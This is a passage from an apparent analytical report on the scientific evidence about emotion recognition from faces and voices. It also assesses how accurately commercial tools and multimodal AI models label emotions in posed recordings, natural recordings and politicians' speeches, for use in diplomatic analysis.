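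Some of the best-known evidence comes from the Fore people of Papua New Guinea. Ekman asked Fore participants to make the face they would make if they were the person in a short story. Then 34 American students watched videotapes of nine of them and chose among six emotion words. The students picked the intended word 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust, but only 27% for surprise and 18% for fear. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports these figures and is a review that critics of emotion-recognition software often rely on. It also describes a later test in which Trobriand Islanders, from another part of Papua New Guinea, labelled Ekman's photographs of the Fore and agreed with his labels no more often than chance.

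Ekman's rivals doubt that each emotion has a standard facial expression. Constructionists such as Lisa Feldman Barrett, who led the review, think that "anger" covers many different episodes, and that what the face does in each one depends on the situation, who else is present, the person's past and even how well they slept.

The psychologist Alan Fridlund treats facial displays as ways of influencing other people. In the *Debate* between Cordaro, Fridlund and colleagues (2015), he denies that a smile conveys happiness and calls it a display that makes friendly contact more likely in some settings. On this view, a negotiator's scowl is an attempt to get a response from the other side and isn't necessarily a sign of anger.

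Another rival account builds on appraisal theory, which Wong used to explain what diplomats learn from each other's emotions. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes the idea that particular elements of an expression come directly from a person's particular judgments about a situation. Observers first infer those judgments and only then name an emotion. If this is right, software that labels a face "anger" without inferring the judgments leaves out what a negotiator would learn most from.

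### The criteria for reading a face

Concluding from a scowl that someone is angry means inferring a cause from its effect. Barrett and colleagues argue that the link between face and feeling must meet four criteria to justify this inference, and they review the evidence on three. A scowl is a reliable sign of anger if people usually scowl when they are angry, and a specific sign if they seldom scowl when they are not. The link generalises if it holds outside the laboratory and in different cultures.

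The fourth criterion, validity, is whether a person's face justifies any conclusion about what they feel. Researchers almost never examine it, because they have no independent way to establish that a participant was, for example, angry. Blood pressure can't establish this, since across hundreds of experiments it sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same in angry people. Most studies therefore ask participants how they felt, and the answers may be wrong.

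The review covers more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. They come from studies of adults in industrialised countries and small remote societies, infants and children, and people blind from birth. Two of the five reviewers list their own earlier papers among the examples of a flawed approach, because participants in those studies saw only posed photographs.

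The reviewers' main evidence on reliability was a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the predicted face in 19% of emotional episodes, with a range of 15% to 25% across individual emotions. The strength of the expression correlated with the measure of emotion at 0.32, which the reviewers class as weak. Barrett told The Times, in *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, a Pocket reprint of an article by Barrett, gives about 35% for a full or partial scowl. By either figure, people usually do not scowl when they are angry, so a calm face is poor evidence that a minister is calm.

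Specificity is mostly unknown, because few researchers reported how often people make a face when they don't have the feeling. Suppose a minister is angry for 5% of a press conference and scowls for a quarter of that time. If the minister also scowls for 5% of the remaining time, perhaps from concentration or bright lights, only about one-fifth of the scowling occurs during anger. If the minister scowls for just 1% of the remaining time, the share is more than half. An analyst who doesn't know how often the minister scowls without being angry can't tell how likely a scowl is to indicate anger.

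Many psychologists took the "Duchenne" smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a mark of genuine happiness. In a field study of 55 judo fighters who had just won, only eight smiled this way, all while interacting with other people. In a second study, 25 of 119 winners smiled this way. Engaging with an audience predicted these smiles better than how happy the fighters said they were.

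On generalisability, the reviewers found no study that measured the spontaneous facial expressions of people in small remote societies during emotional events. The usual evidence for universality comes from recognition tests, in which people match posed photographs to a list of emotion words. Westerners choose the expected word about 85% of the time, according to Lisa Feldman Barrett's website, but much of that agreement comes from the list. When researchers let speakers of five languages use their own words, they gave the expected label or a synonym at most 49% of the time for any face. By the reviewers' standard, a universal expression should reach 70 to 90%.

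### A weak link or a large effect

Durán and Fernández-Dols later extended their meta-analysis in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions* (2021). In studies that coded complete expressions with the Facial Action Coding System, the predicted face accompanied the emotion 13% of the time. The figure rose to 23% when they also included partial expressions and other coding methods. The average correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and that of the expression was 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably produce their predicted faces.

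*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply, draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It argues that the association between emotions and predicted facial signals is larger than 76% of the pooled effects previously reported in personality and social psychology. It also criticises leaving out studies that followed the same person through several emotions and excluding "amusement" from the main analysis of happiness, and argues that including these studies would make the association even stronger.

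The two sides disagree more about what counts as reliable than about the numbers. A correlation of 0.30 supports the claim that faces and feelings are connected, but it helps little in judging one person. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone whose expression is stronger than average has about a 60% chance of also having a stronger feeling than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

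Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who defend a revised version of the basic-emotion view, accepted much of this in their 2015 exchange with Fridlund. They put the correlations at 0.25 to 0.40 and called them weak. They replied that laboratory situations seldom resemble the events that provoke real anger or fear, and that people express emotion with more than the face. Embarrassment, for example, involves a controlled smile with a lowered head and averted eyes, and people can convey gratitude by touch but not by any distinct expression. Keltner and Cordaro also expect the meaning of a display to depend on the person's status. They would not read embarrassment in a powerful person as submission, so findings from studies of students may not apply to prime ministers.

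The link between expression and feeling is stronger when researchers follow one person through events whose meaning is clear. In *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a study of competitive tennis matches, the correlation within each player was 0.58 for positive emotion after won points and 0.64 for negative emotion after lost ones. By the earlier calculation, that raises the 60% to about 70%. This supports comparing leaders with their own usual manner. However, a tennis point ends in an obvious win or loss, while a speaker might be reacting to any of dozens of things in a speech about a border.

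### Similar faces on similar occasions

Many researchers still think that some expressions are universal. In a 2014 survey, 119 of the 149 emotion scientists who responded saw compelling evidence for universal facial or vocal signals, although the survey had no questions about how much expressions vary.

The largest study on their side is *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020). Untrained annotators labelled the expressions they saw in video clips, and the researchers trained a neural network on the labels. They then applied it to six million public videos from 144 countries, as Cowen and Prasad (2021) explain in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*. Other software identified the occasion in each video. Faces that people associate with amusement were more common in videos of practical jokes, those associated with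 awe in videos of fireworks, and those associated with triumph in videos of sporting events.

The team ran the analysis twice, on three million videos each time. In the first run, the software identified the occasion from the images as well as the title and description, so it might have picked up clues from the faces. In the second run it used only the text, and the results held. The 12 world regions shared about 70% of the associations between expressions and occasions, and neighbouring regions were more alike than distant ones.

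This is strong evidence that people on different continents make similar faces on similar occasions. It is much weaker evidence that a face reveals a feeling, because nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. The 70% compares patterns between regions and does not mean that an expression indicates the matching emotion 70% of the time. A face can be more common at fireworks than elsewhere even if most spectators never make it. The researchers also knew the occasion and looked for the face, whereas an analyst sees the face and tries to work out what caused it.

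A later experiment is closer to the analyst's question because participants reported their feelings. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, researchers collected 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. They identified 21 dimensions of reported feeling, and facial movements predicted at least 12 of them. This is better evidence that faces carry information about feelings than any recognition test provides. The researchers also found "massive individual differences" in experience, so a pattern across 45,000 reactions may be a poor guide to any single one.

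*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* reports that expressions for 12 emotion concepts, including anger, joy and pain, had the same meaning to viewers in all six countries studied. Others had only similar meanings. One expression meant "contemplation" to viewers in some countries and "doubt" to viewers in others, a difference that would matter to a negotiator who had just made an offer.

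How viewers interpret a face is a separate question from what the person feels. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue in *Faking It Isn’t Making It* that researchers have confused these two questions, along with a third, which is what expressions people actually produce. Emotion-recognition systems learn mainly from viewers' labels, so if viewers everywhere interpreted faces the same way, the systems' output would be more consistent across countries but no closer to what the speaker feels.

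### Display rules and reading strangers

Basic-emotion theorists attribute much of the variation in expression between cultures to learned display rules. In one experiment, Japanese and American students watched stressful films. When a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students covered their negative feelings with smiles, while the Americans' expressions stayed the same.

Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, reviewed 21 studies of the faces people from different cultures make. They conclude that spontaneous expressions are largely universal, while posed ones vary more. But cultures differed in eight of the 14 studies that looked only at spontaneous expressions, mostly in how often or how intensely people showed an emotion. One reviewed study, of 84 athletes at the 2004 Olympics, suggests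 that the differences arise after the first reaction. Winners and losers from all regions initially reacted alike, but within a few seconds athletes from more collectivist cultures began to mask their feelings.

If the first seconds are the most revealing, a reaction to an unexpected question at a press conference reveals more than a prepared speech. But the athletes had just won or lost a medal, and few diplomatic moments are as sudden or as important to one person. Supporters of Ekman have also looked for "micro-expressions", facial expressions lasting 20 to 500 milliseconds that supposedly reveal a concealed emotion. Küster and colleagues consider the concept questionable because micro-expressions are extremely rare and the theory lacks empirical support.

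Display rules make it harder to test a reading of an individual. If an analyst takes a scowl as anger and a calm face as controlled anger, neither expression can count as evidence against the analyst's reading. Barrett and colleagues also argue that display rules, cultural accents and measurement error cannot fully explain how much expressions vary. In their view, the prototypical expressions are Western stereotypes of emotion, so departures from them need no special explanation.

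The same facial movement also has different uses in different cultures. A quick raise of the eyebrows is a greeting between friends in the United States and Europe, an impolite greeting between adults in Japan, and a "yes" in Samoa. The standard faces for surprise and fear use the same muscles. Posed expressions also vary by culture. In one study from Gallant and colleagues' review, Japanese participants acting out a scenario involving disgust did not make the expected disgust face.

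People partly learn such differences by growing up with them. In a 2002 meta-analysis, Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady found that people recognise emotions better in members of their own cultural group. About 95% of the articles they summarised used tests with a fixed list of answers, so the evidence is more about matching posed faces to listed words than about real conversations. Gallant and colleagues note that living abroad may quickly change how well someone reads people from another culture. A diplomat who has spent three years in Tokyo may therefore read a Japanese minister better than a colleague at headquarters.

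### The voice

The voice gives more direct evidence of arousal than the face does, because people who become agitated or excited breathe harder and their larynx muscles tense. More air pressure makes the voice louder, and tighter vocal folds vibrate faster, which raises the pitch. Agitated speakers also tend to talk faster and vary their pitch more. Tired or dejected speakers usually do the reverse. A listener can often hear these differences without understanding the language.

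It is harder to hear whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, because joy and fury both make people loud and high-pitched. They differ in subtler features, such as the harshness of the voice and the melody of a sentence, and very often in the words. This fits the Canadian parliamentary ratings described earlier, in which transcripts conveyed sentiment well but arousal hardly at all.

Some researchers think that voices convey more than this. Hume AI, an emotion-recognition company that Alan Cowen founded, cites a study of over 2,000 speech samples from five cultures in which listeners reliably recognised 12 emotions from tune, rhythm and timbre. Like the recognition tests for faces, the study doesn't show whether the speakers felt those emotions.

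It is safer to treat even arousal as a description of the sound than of the speaker, as the mismatch in El-Tawil and colleagues' monologues showed. People also raise their voices for reasons unrelated to emotion, such as a noisy hall, a distant microphone or a habit of public speaking. If a leader sounds more agitated than ten minutes earlier in the same room, that is better evidence of what they feel than loudness alone.

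### What an analyst can infer from one clip

An analyst can reasonably report what is visible or audible. A colleague can check a statement such as "The minister lowered her brows and spoke louder and faster when the fishing clause came up" against the recording. They can also check a rough judgment that the minister appeared more worked up than before, as long as it describes only how she looked and sounded.

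Saying that a minister was angry is a much stronger claim than saying that the minister scowled. Angry people usually don't scowl, and nobody knows how often a particular minister scowls for other reasons. The minister may be following a display rule that the analyst has never learned, or deliberately sending a message to the other side. Better software would not solve this problem, because even a perfect measurement of the face would not show what caused the expression. Context helps, but an analyst who knows that the other delegation has just rejected the minister's main demand learns less from the face.

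Küster and colleagues point out that a company predicting purchases may not need to know whether a frown means displeasure or concentration, provided it predicts the choice correctly. A ministry could take the same approach if one leader's lowered brows had regularly come before a refusal. It would need a long record of that leader's expressions and the decisions that followed, which a single clip cannot provide.

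## How often the tools are right on posed and everyday recordings

To build such a record of one leader's expressions, a ministry would need software that labels ordinary footage correctly. The best-known accuracy scores come from tests on photographs of people who posed an emotion on request. Scores are lower, sometimes by more than half, when the faces come from film scenes or from people reacting to something. In almost all these tests, an answer counts as correct if it matches the label researchers gave the recording.

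### Posed faces

Lewinski and colleagues reported that the commercial program FaceReader labelled 89% of posed photographs correctly. Stöckli and colleagues reported 97% for FACET and 73% for AFFDEX, two rival products. Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues collected these results in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (PLOS ONE, 2020), then ran a larger test.

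Posed photographs suit the software. Researchers tell people which emotion to show, and the people make the textbook face for it without talking, looking straight into the camera in good light. *Read My Face*, a comparison of facial software with bodily measurements of emotion, lists much the same conditions as those where software can best replace human observers. Developers have also trained most programs on pictures like these. Since the programs choose among only six or seven labels, guessing alone would get about one in six right.

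The tools are less accurate when expressions are less standard. FACET's accuracy fell to 63% on videos of people imitating real-life expressions. CERT, an earlier version of FACET, was right about 89% of intense, stereotypical expressions but only 21% of subtle ones. The accuracy of people judging the same clips fell only from 88% to 79%.

Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues (2020), in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, ran the emotion recognition software FACET on 3,812 videos. It correctly identified the emotion in about 70% of the posed clips and 45% of the spontaneous ones, which researchers had recorded while people watched films or did tasks meant to provoke an emotion. Accuracy on single databases ranged from 26% to 97%, so a vendor could advertise a much higher figure by choosing which database to test on.

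FACET reached 97% on two databases in which people made a specified expression or facial movement, but only 34% on 50 clips of actors playing out emotional scenes. Both kinds of recording were posed, so posing alone does not explain the high scores. FACET was right more often when a face more closely matched the textbook muscle pattern for its emotion. Accuracy fell when people tilted or moved their heads, as politicians do at a lectern.

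The same researchers showed 162 of the clips to 124 people, who were right 65% of the time, as was FACET. People also did worse on the clips they considered more natural. Everyday expressions are therefore hard for people as well as software, although the next two tests show that most software does worse on them than people do.

### Eight commercial tools on the same videos

Dupré and colleagues tested eight commercial products on 937 short videos, 467 posed and 470 spontaneous. For the posed videos, a psychologist instructed 78 people to act out six emotions one at a time. The spontaneous videos showed students at the University of Texas at Dallas reacting to scenes from films and television programmes. Fourteen volunteers watched all the videos and chose one of the six emotions or "no/other emotion" for each.

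The volunteers were right 72% of the time, and the eight tools averaged 54%. FACET was the most accurate tool at 62%, followed by FaceReader and Neurodata Lab's tool (57% each), Visage Technologies (55%), Microsoft (53%), AFFDEX (50%), MorphCast (49%) and CrowdEmotion (48%). On posed clips, the two best tools were nearly as accurate as the volunteers. Most of the tools did worse on spontaneous clips, though still better than chance.

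The spontaneous half of the test has two weaknesses. The people who built the database labelled the clips by their own judgement, and nobody checked the labels. The clips were also spread very unevenly across emotions, with 196 of happiness, 13 of fear and only three of anger. A program that answered "happiness" every time would have been right about 42% of the spontaneous clips. The test therefore gives almost no evidence of how well the tools detect spontaneous anger, which is probably the emotion diplomats ask about most.

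Other research suggests that the tools detect spontaneous reactions poorly. According to Küster and colleagues, when people reacted freely to emotive pictures, FACET and AFFDEX were barely better than chance at telling pleasant from unpleasant reactions. Höfling and colleagues found that software scores closely followed people's own ratings of pleasant scenes, but found no evidence that the software could detect unpleasant reactions.

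### Film stills, emotion by emotion

Küntzler, Höfling and Alpers (2021), in *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions*, compared FaceReader, Microsoft's Azure service and Megvii's Face++. They used 1,246 posed laboratory photographs, with equal numbers for each of seven labels, and 1,387 stills from films such as the *Harry Potter* series. The makers of the film collection had searched subtitles for emotional words, and trained coders had then labelled the scenes. The film expressions were also acted, but raters judged them much more genuine than the laboratory ones.

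For each label, the table gives the percentage of faces that each tool recognised, first for the posed photographs and then for the film stills.

| Label | Azure | Face++ | FaceReader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 100 → 94 | 94 → 40 | 99 → 68 |
| Joy | 100 → 85 | 99 → 48 | 100 → 42 |
| Anger | 51 → 38 | 49 → 15 | 96 → 14 |
| Disgust | 85 → 10 | 89 → 16 | 97 → 15 |
| Sadness | 88 → 48 | 81 → 19 | 98 → 16 |
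| Fear | 46 → 3 | 40 → 18 | 88 → 0 |
| Surprise | 98 → 56 | 97 → 66 | 98 → 34 |
| All faces | 81 → 57 | 79 → 32 | 97 → 31 |

FaceReader was the most accurate tool on the posed photographs and the least accurate on the film stills, so a ministry that chose a product by its posed score could choose the wrong one. Its 31% accuracy on the stills excludes the 74% that the researchers discarded because the program found no face or rated the image as too poor. If discarded stills count as failures, FaceReader was right on about 8% of the stills and Azure on about 45%.

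All three tools labelled many emotional film faces as neutral. When Azure labelled a still neutral, it was right only 38% of the time, and FaceReader was right 20% of the time. A report that a minister "remained neutral" may therefore mean only that the software missed an expression. The tools also overused "surprise". The researchers suggest this may be because actors' mouths are open when they speak, as are those of politicians giving speeches.

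Azure's anger flags look much better on these stills. It found only 38% of the angry stills, but 87% of the faces it flagged as angry were labelled angry. However, about one in six of the stills it processed showed anger, a far higher share than in most speeches. If Azure made errors at the same rates on a speech in which 2% of frames showed anger, only about 40% of its anger flags would be right.

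Azure performed about as well as human raters on the film stills overall, and better on surprise and disgust. Human raters were more accurate than all three tools on anger and fear, but they labelled faces meant to show disgust as angry more often than as disgusted.

Software is better at measuring facial muscle movements, called action units, than at naming emotions. *Automatic facial coding predicts self-report of emotion, advertisement and brand effects*, a study of people watching commercials, cites 71% to 93% agreement between software and trained human coders on action units. This is another reason to report a lowered brow rather than "anger".

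### Acted and natural speech

Voice tools also do better with acted recordings than with natural speech. In a typical acted collection, a few people read the same sentences in several emotions, so the tone is the only clue. In natural speech the words vary, the emotion is often mild or mixed, and listeners frequently disagree about it.

In *VoxEmo*, Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested two open language models that accept audio, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, on 28 acted and seven natural collections of recordings in 15 languages. Neither model received extra training on the collections. Even with the best of five instructions, both had F1 scores, averaged over the emotions, below 20 out of 100 on eight collections. They also scored lower than ordinary classifiers trained on the same collection in all 30 possible comparisons. Both models are fairly small, so the results do not show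 what the strongest commercial systems can do.

Qwen2-Audio's score depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. The gap between the best and worst wording was over 20 points on 11 collections and reached 49 on one. Asking it to transcribe the speech first lowered its score on most acted collections, by almost 47 points in one case, but raised it on six of the seven natural ones. This suggests that it recognised emotion in natural speech partly from the words, which an analyst with a transcript already has.

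*Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025), which describes an entry in a 2025 contest on natural speech, reports that the contest's test set excluded clips on which listeners could not agree, as in the MSP-Podcast study described earlier. An analyst cannot skip the ambiguous parts of a speech, so the tools would probably be less accurate in use than in the contest.

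Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping listeners' disagreement in the labels. If five listeners hear a clip and two choose anger, two sadness and one neutral, the correct answer is 40% anger, 40% sadness and 20% neutral. The language models matched this spread of opinions better than they matched the majority's choice, which is the usual standard. For a diplomat, "listeners would be split between anger and sadness" is a more accurate report than either label alone.

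#### Training on one collection and testing on another

A speech model usually loses accuracy on recordings from a collection it has not trained on. A ministry would face this problem because a vendor is unlikely to have trained its product on a particular country's finance minister. Collections may differ in language, microphones, speaking style and list of emotions, and Zhang and colleagues warn that many comparisons do not separate these differences. The labels can also differ in meaning, since in most acted collections they record the emotion the actor was supposed to show, while in natural ones they record the emotion listeners heard.

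Researchers usually make such tests easier by keeping only the emotions that both collections share. *Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking* (2025) compares models within and across five acted collections in English, German, Greek and Mexican Spanish, and limits the test to happiness, fear, sadness, anger and disgust. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) trains a model on podcasts with eight emotion labels and tests it on another collection with four. Neither test covers emotions outside these lists, such as impatience.

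Some models may also have been trained on the test recordings. The published training data for Audio Flamingo 3 includes two of the collections in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, and the makers of Qwen2-Audio have not disclosed its training data. A high score on a well-known collection is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on a new speaker.

### Where models stand in 2025 and 2026

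General-purpose AI models now match or beat human raters on several tests of emotion recognition. GPT-4o outperformed people on a test of judging what someone is thinking or feeling from a photograph of their eyes, according to *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* (Piterman, Dery and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a film-based test of social understanding on which AI models did as well as people or better. The films contained dialogue as well as faces and voices, so it is unclear how much of the models' success came from the words.

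Piterman and colleagues tested gestures and tone of voice separately, using three of Google's older Gemini models. People and Gemini 2.0 Flash each recognised the emotion from tone of voice 45% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Pro 47%. People recognised it from gestures 77% of the time and the best model 71%. That model did better than people on positive gestures (85% against 76%) but worse on negative ones (59% against 77%). Two of the models often mistook angry gestures for disgust. A tool that is worse at recognising negative emotions would be least reliable when talks were going badly.

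Licht compared newer models on acted videos in which 24 actors spoke one of two sentences, such as "Kids are talking by the door", with different emotions and intensities. Ratings from the best model, Qwen 3 Omni, had a correlation of 0.715 with the average human rating of intensity. After adjusting for noise in the human ratings, Licht put the correlation at 0.83, above those ratings' own reliability of 0.74. On real parliamentary debates, however, no model's ratings had more than a moderate correlation with human ratings.

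Results on other tests are also uneven. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored from 25 to 76 out of 100 on the emotion-recognition tests in *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (2026). On *E³mo-Bench*, where 1 is perfect agreement with human ratings, the open model Emotion-Qwen scored 0.66 for how pleasant the expressed emotion was and 0.43 for arousal.

#### Better than a second expert

The strongest result for the software comes from Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*. They used 2,500 computer-generated portraits to test 11 open models that accept images. Four psychology experts had rated each portrait for 40 emotions, from 0 (absent) to 7 (as strong as possible). The researchers focused on the five emotions the experts agreed on most: elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude. They measured agreement with a coefficient that is 1 for a perfect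 match and about 0 for chance, and that penalises large differences more than small ones.

Two experts agreed with each other at 0.468. All 11 models agreed more closely than that with an individual expert, averaging 0.553. The exception was anger, on which the models averaged 0.458 and six fell below the experts' own agreement.

The result depended on how the researchers questioned the models. An earlier evaluation had required models to list exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detected three had to make up the other 22. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about zero under that instruction and 0.43 under another. Hallmen and colleagues instead asked "Does this face express anger?", repeated the question for each of the other emotions, and recorded the probability the model gave to "yes". When the same models wrote out their ratings as a list, they averaged 0.425, below the experts. An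 official who types a question into an AI assistant normally gets a written answer, and so may get less accurate readings than the models can produce.

The researchers also had to convert the probabilities to the experts' scale, using portraits that experts had already rated. Without that step, only two of the 11 models clearly exceeded the level of agreement among the experts. A ministry that wanted the better readings would therefore need its own set of expert-rated faces. On photographs of real people posing six expressions, the new way of asking improved accuracy by only three percentage points on average, and it made two models less accurate.

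### What agreement with raters leaves out

A model can agree with an expert better than another expert does because individual ratings are noisy. For one portrait in the test, an expert gave relief the maximum score of 7 while two others saw none. Averaging several people's ratings cancels out some of these differences, and the average of three experts agreed with the fourth at 0.563, about as well as the models did. The models had learned to predict roughly what a small panel would say. That is useful if an analyst wants a panel's opinion quickly and cheaply, but it does not show that the models detected anything the panel missed.

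None of these tests shows that a model can detect what someone feels. The portraits in the strongest test do not depict real people, so there was no feeling to detect. The actors in Licht's videos were performing, so a model could correctly label one of them as angry even if the actor felt no anger.

A model that matches raters perfectly also repeats their mistakes about what a person feels. For a rough calculation, suppose the raters' judgements correlate with the real feeling at 0.30, the average that Durán and Fernández-Dols found between expressions and reported emotions. A model that copied the raters exactly would also reach 0.30. One that matched them as well as Qwen 3 Omni did on acted videos (0.715) would reach about 0.21, assuming it detected nothing about the feeling that they missed. A person this second model scored above average would have about a 57% chance of feeling the emotion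 more strongly than average, only slightly below the 60% for a perfect copy of the raters.

Models can also copy human judgements that have no basis. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* describes experiments in which AI models judged people's competence from their faces. GPT-4o made the choice that human prejudice would predict in 88% of 600 trials, GPT-5 in 94% and Gemini 3 Flash in 96%. If human ratings had been the ground truth, the two newer models would have looked more accurate, although nobody can see competence in a face.

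## What the tools report about politicians and negotiators

Researchers have imperfect labels for recordings of actors, based on the emotion each actor was told to show. They have no such labels for politicians, who were not told which emotion to show or asked afterwards what they felt. The most direct tests therefore compare the tools with one another. If two programs give the same frame different labels, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both may be making the same mistake.

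Most of this work comes from Khurshid Ahmad, Carl Vogel and their students at Trinity College Dublin. They chose political speeches partly because politicians control their faces in public, but not completely, so the footage falls between posed and spontaneous expression.

### Four tools and 71 speakers

*Agreement and disagreement between major emotion recognition systems* (Vogel and Ahmad, 2023) compared two programs that read faces, AFFDEX and FACET, and two that analyse the voice, openSMILE and Vokaturi. The researchers used 16.66 hours of video of 64 politicians and seven government spokespersons, about 14 minutes per person. The speakers were 25 women and 46 men aged 32 to 85, whom the researchers classed as White European (34), East Asian (19) and South Asian (18). The tools disagreed markedly about which emotion was present in each frame. They disagreed more about women than about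 men, and more about South and East Asians than about White Europeans.

For a student dissertation, *Performance Comparison of Emotion Recognition Systems, and Validation of Physical Correlates*, Jiang (2022) ran the same four programs as Vogel and Ahmad on 45 videos of 15 Chinese politicians and 212 videos of 56 politicians from ten other countries. The dissertation almost certainly uses the same footage as their study, because Ahmad supervised it and its totals of 71 people and 16.66 hours match. It explains Vogel and Ahmad's result but is not independent support for it.

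Jiang cut every shot that showed no face or more than one, which made the material easier for the software. The main measure was a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tools put all the moments in the same order from least to most angry and 0 if their orderings are unrelated.

| Recordings | Face tools, joy | Face tools, anger | Voice tools, happiness | Voice tools, anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted clips | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
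| Politicians from ten other countries | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Chinese politicians | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The acted clips make the voice tools look better than they are, because the makers of both tools had trained them on that collection. On politicians, agreement fell sharply. If AFFDEX scores a frame of a Chinese politician as angrier than average, there is about a 60% chance that FACET will too, by the rough calculation used earlier for faces and feelings. For joy, the chance is about 54%. If the two tools' scores were unrelated, it would be 50%.

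Two tools can agree closely and still both be inaccurate. On the acted clips, which were labelled with the emotion the actors were told to show, the two face tools ranked anger similarly (0.80). But AFFDEX correctly identified only 3% of the angry clips and FACET 30%, because both tended to classify angry faces as disgusted or surprised.

For one politician's video, Jiang plotted the anger scores over time. AFFDEX put the angriest moment at 181.5 seconds, with a probability of 70%. FACET put it at 222 seconds, with a probability of 62%, and gave a low probability of anger at the moment AFFDEX had picked. Their peaks for joy were 48 seconds apart. The voice tools differed more. In one recording, openSMILE's anger score peaked between seconds 2 and 4, at a probability of under 3%, while Vokaturi gave anger a probability of 99.99% nearly four minutes in. An analyst trying to identify which sentence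 upset a minister would get a different answer from each product.

The correlations in the table may even overstate how well the tools agree about a single speech. For the non-Chinese politicians, the correlation between the face tools' anger scores was 0.52 overall, but 0.48 among the men and 0.41 among the women. The overall figure is higher than both, probably because the two tools tend to score the same sex as angrier. That part of the agreement reflects who is speaking and doesn't help an analyst identify when a particular speaker became angry.

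#### Which emotion they agree on

*Comparing the Performance of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems on Real-Life Videos* (Ahmad, Wang, Vogel and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by the same group, tested three face tools on 45 videos of politicians aged 40 to 78 (219,150 frames). Microsoft's Azure service, AFFDEX and FACET gave similar results for some emotions, especially joy, but differed on others such as anger.

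Jiang found the reverse, with AFFDEX and FACET agreeing better on anger than on joy in both sets of politicians. A ministry therefore cannot assume that smiles are the safe expression to read. Both studies came from the same research group and used these two products, but the second used new footage with different speakers and a different number of tools, and either difference might explain the change.

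*Judgments Of Emotional Reactions By Facial Emotion Recognition System* (Malpani, 2024) found that AFFDEX and FACET differed on posed faces, spontaneous faces and politicians' faces, and traced the differences to how the two programs measured action units. Reporting a lowered brow instead of "anger" is still good advice, but a person should check the brow, since two programs may not agree that it moved.

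#### Women, men and Chinese officials

The gap between men and women is less regular than Vogel and Ahmad's summary suggests. Among politicians from outside China, the tools agreed less about women on every comparison Jiang made, by 0.05 to 0.12. Among Chinese politicians, the pattern mostly reversed. The face tools' rankings of joy correlated at 0.30 for women and 0.01 for men, and they agreed more about men only on facial anger. There were only four Chinese women, so one unusual speaker could have produced the reversal.

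Jiang suggests that the tools agree less about Chinese politicians because their makers trained them on few Asian faces and no Mandarin speech. That is plausible, but the footage differed too. All the Chinese videos came from the accounts of two official outlets, China Daily and China Net Live, and words such as "epidemic", "control" and "prevent" were among the most frequent. Officials reading out public health measures may hardly change their expression, and two programs ranking such tiny changes will agree on little even if both work properly. The cause makes little practical difference to a desk officer who covers Beijing, because much of the available footage is of briefings like these.

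Jiang also reports that each tool's joy and anger scores differed significantly by ethnicity, gender and age. These tests show very little. They use well over a million video frames from only 71 people, and successive frames, 35 milliseconds apart, are nearly identical, so almost any difference will be statistically significant. The tests also can't show whether older politicians really look angrier or the software just scores them that way.

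### Face against voice against words

Face and voice tools agreed about as often as chance would predict on which parts of a speech were angry or joyful, so a voice tool seems unlikely to settle a disagreement between two face tools. Jiang divided the speeches into about 27,000 two-second blocks, took each tool's top emotion for each block, and compared which blocks the face and voice tools labelled angry or joyful. Agreement was measured with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Over all speakers, the 16 comparisons ranged from −0.05 to 0.04.

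Jiang also analysed the words of the Chinese speeches, using automatic transcripts and two Chinese lists of positive and negative terms. Agreement between the word-list results and the four biometric tools was no better, at −0.03 to 0.07. This is partly due to the method, because a word list marks single words, and an official can use many negative ones about an epidemic without being angry. The face–voice result is also partly an artefact, since openSMILE appears to have hardly ever chosen joy or anger for the Chinese politicians and so could rarely agree with a tool that did.

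Jiang offers another explanation, which an advocate of the software might prefer. Ekman's idea of "leakage" holds that people who hide a feeling may control one channel but reveal the feeling in another. On that view, a mismatch such as a calm face with an angry voice is what an intelligence analyst should look for, not an error.

Leakage of concealed emotion can't explain why AFFDEX and FACET disagree about the same face in the same frame. And if face and voice match no more often than chance across 71 speakers, the tools normally report a mismatch. An analyst who treats a mismatch as a sign of concealment would have to believe that nearly every politician is concealing something nearly all the time. Even if that were true, a mismatch wouldn't help the analyst tell one occasion from another.

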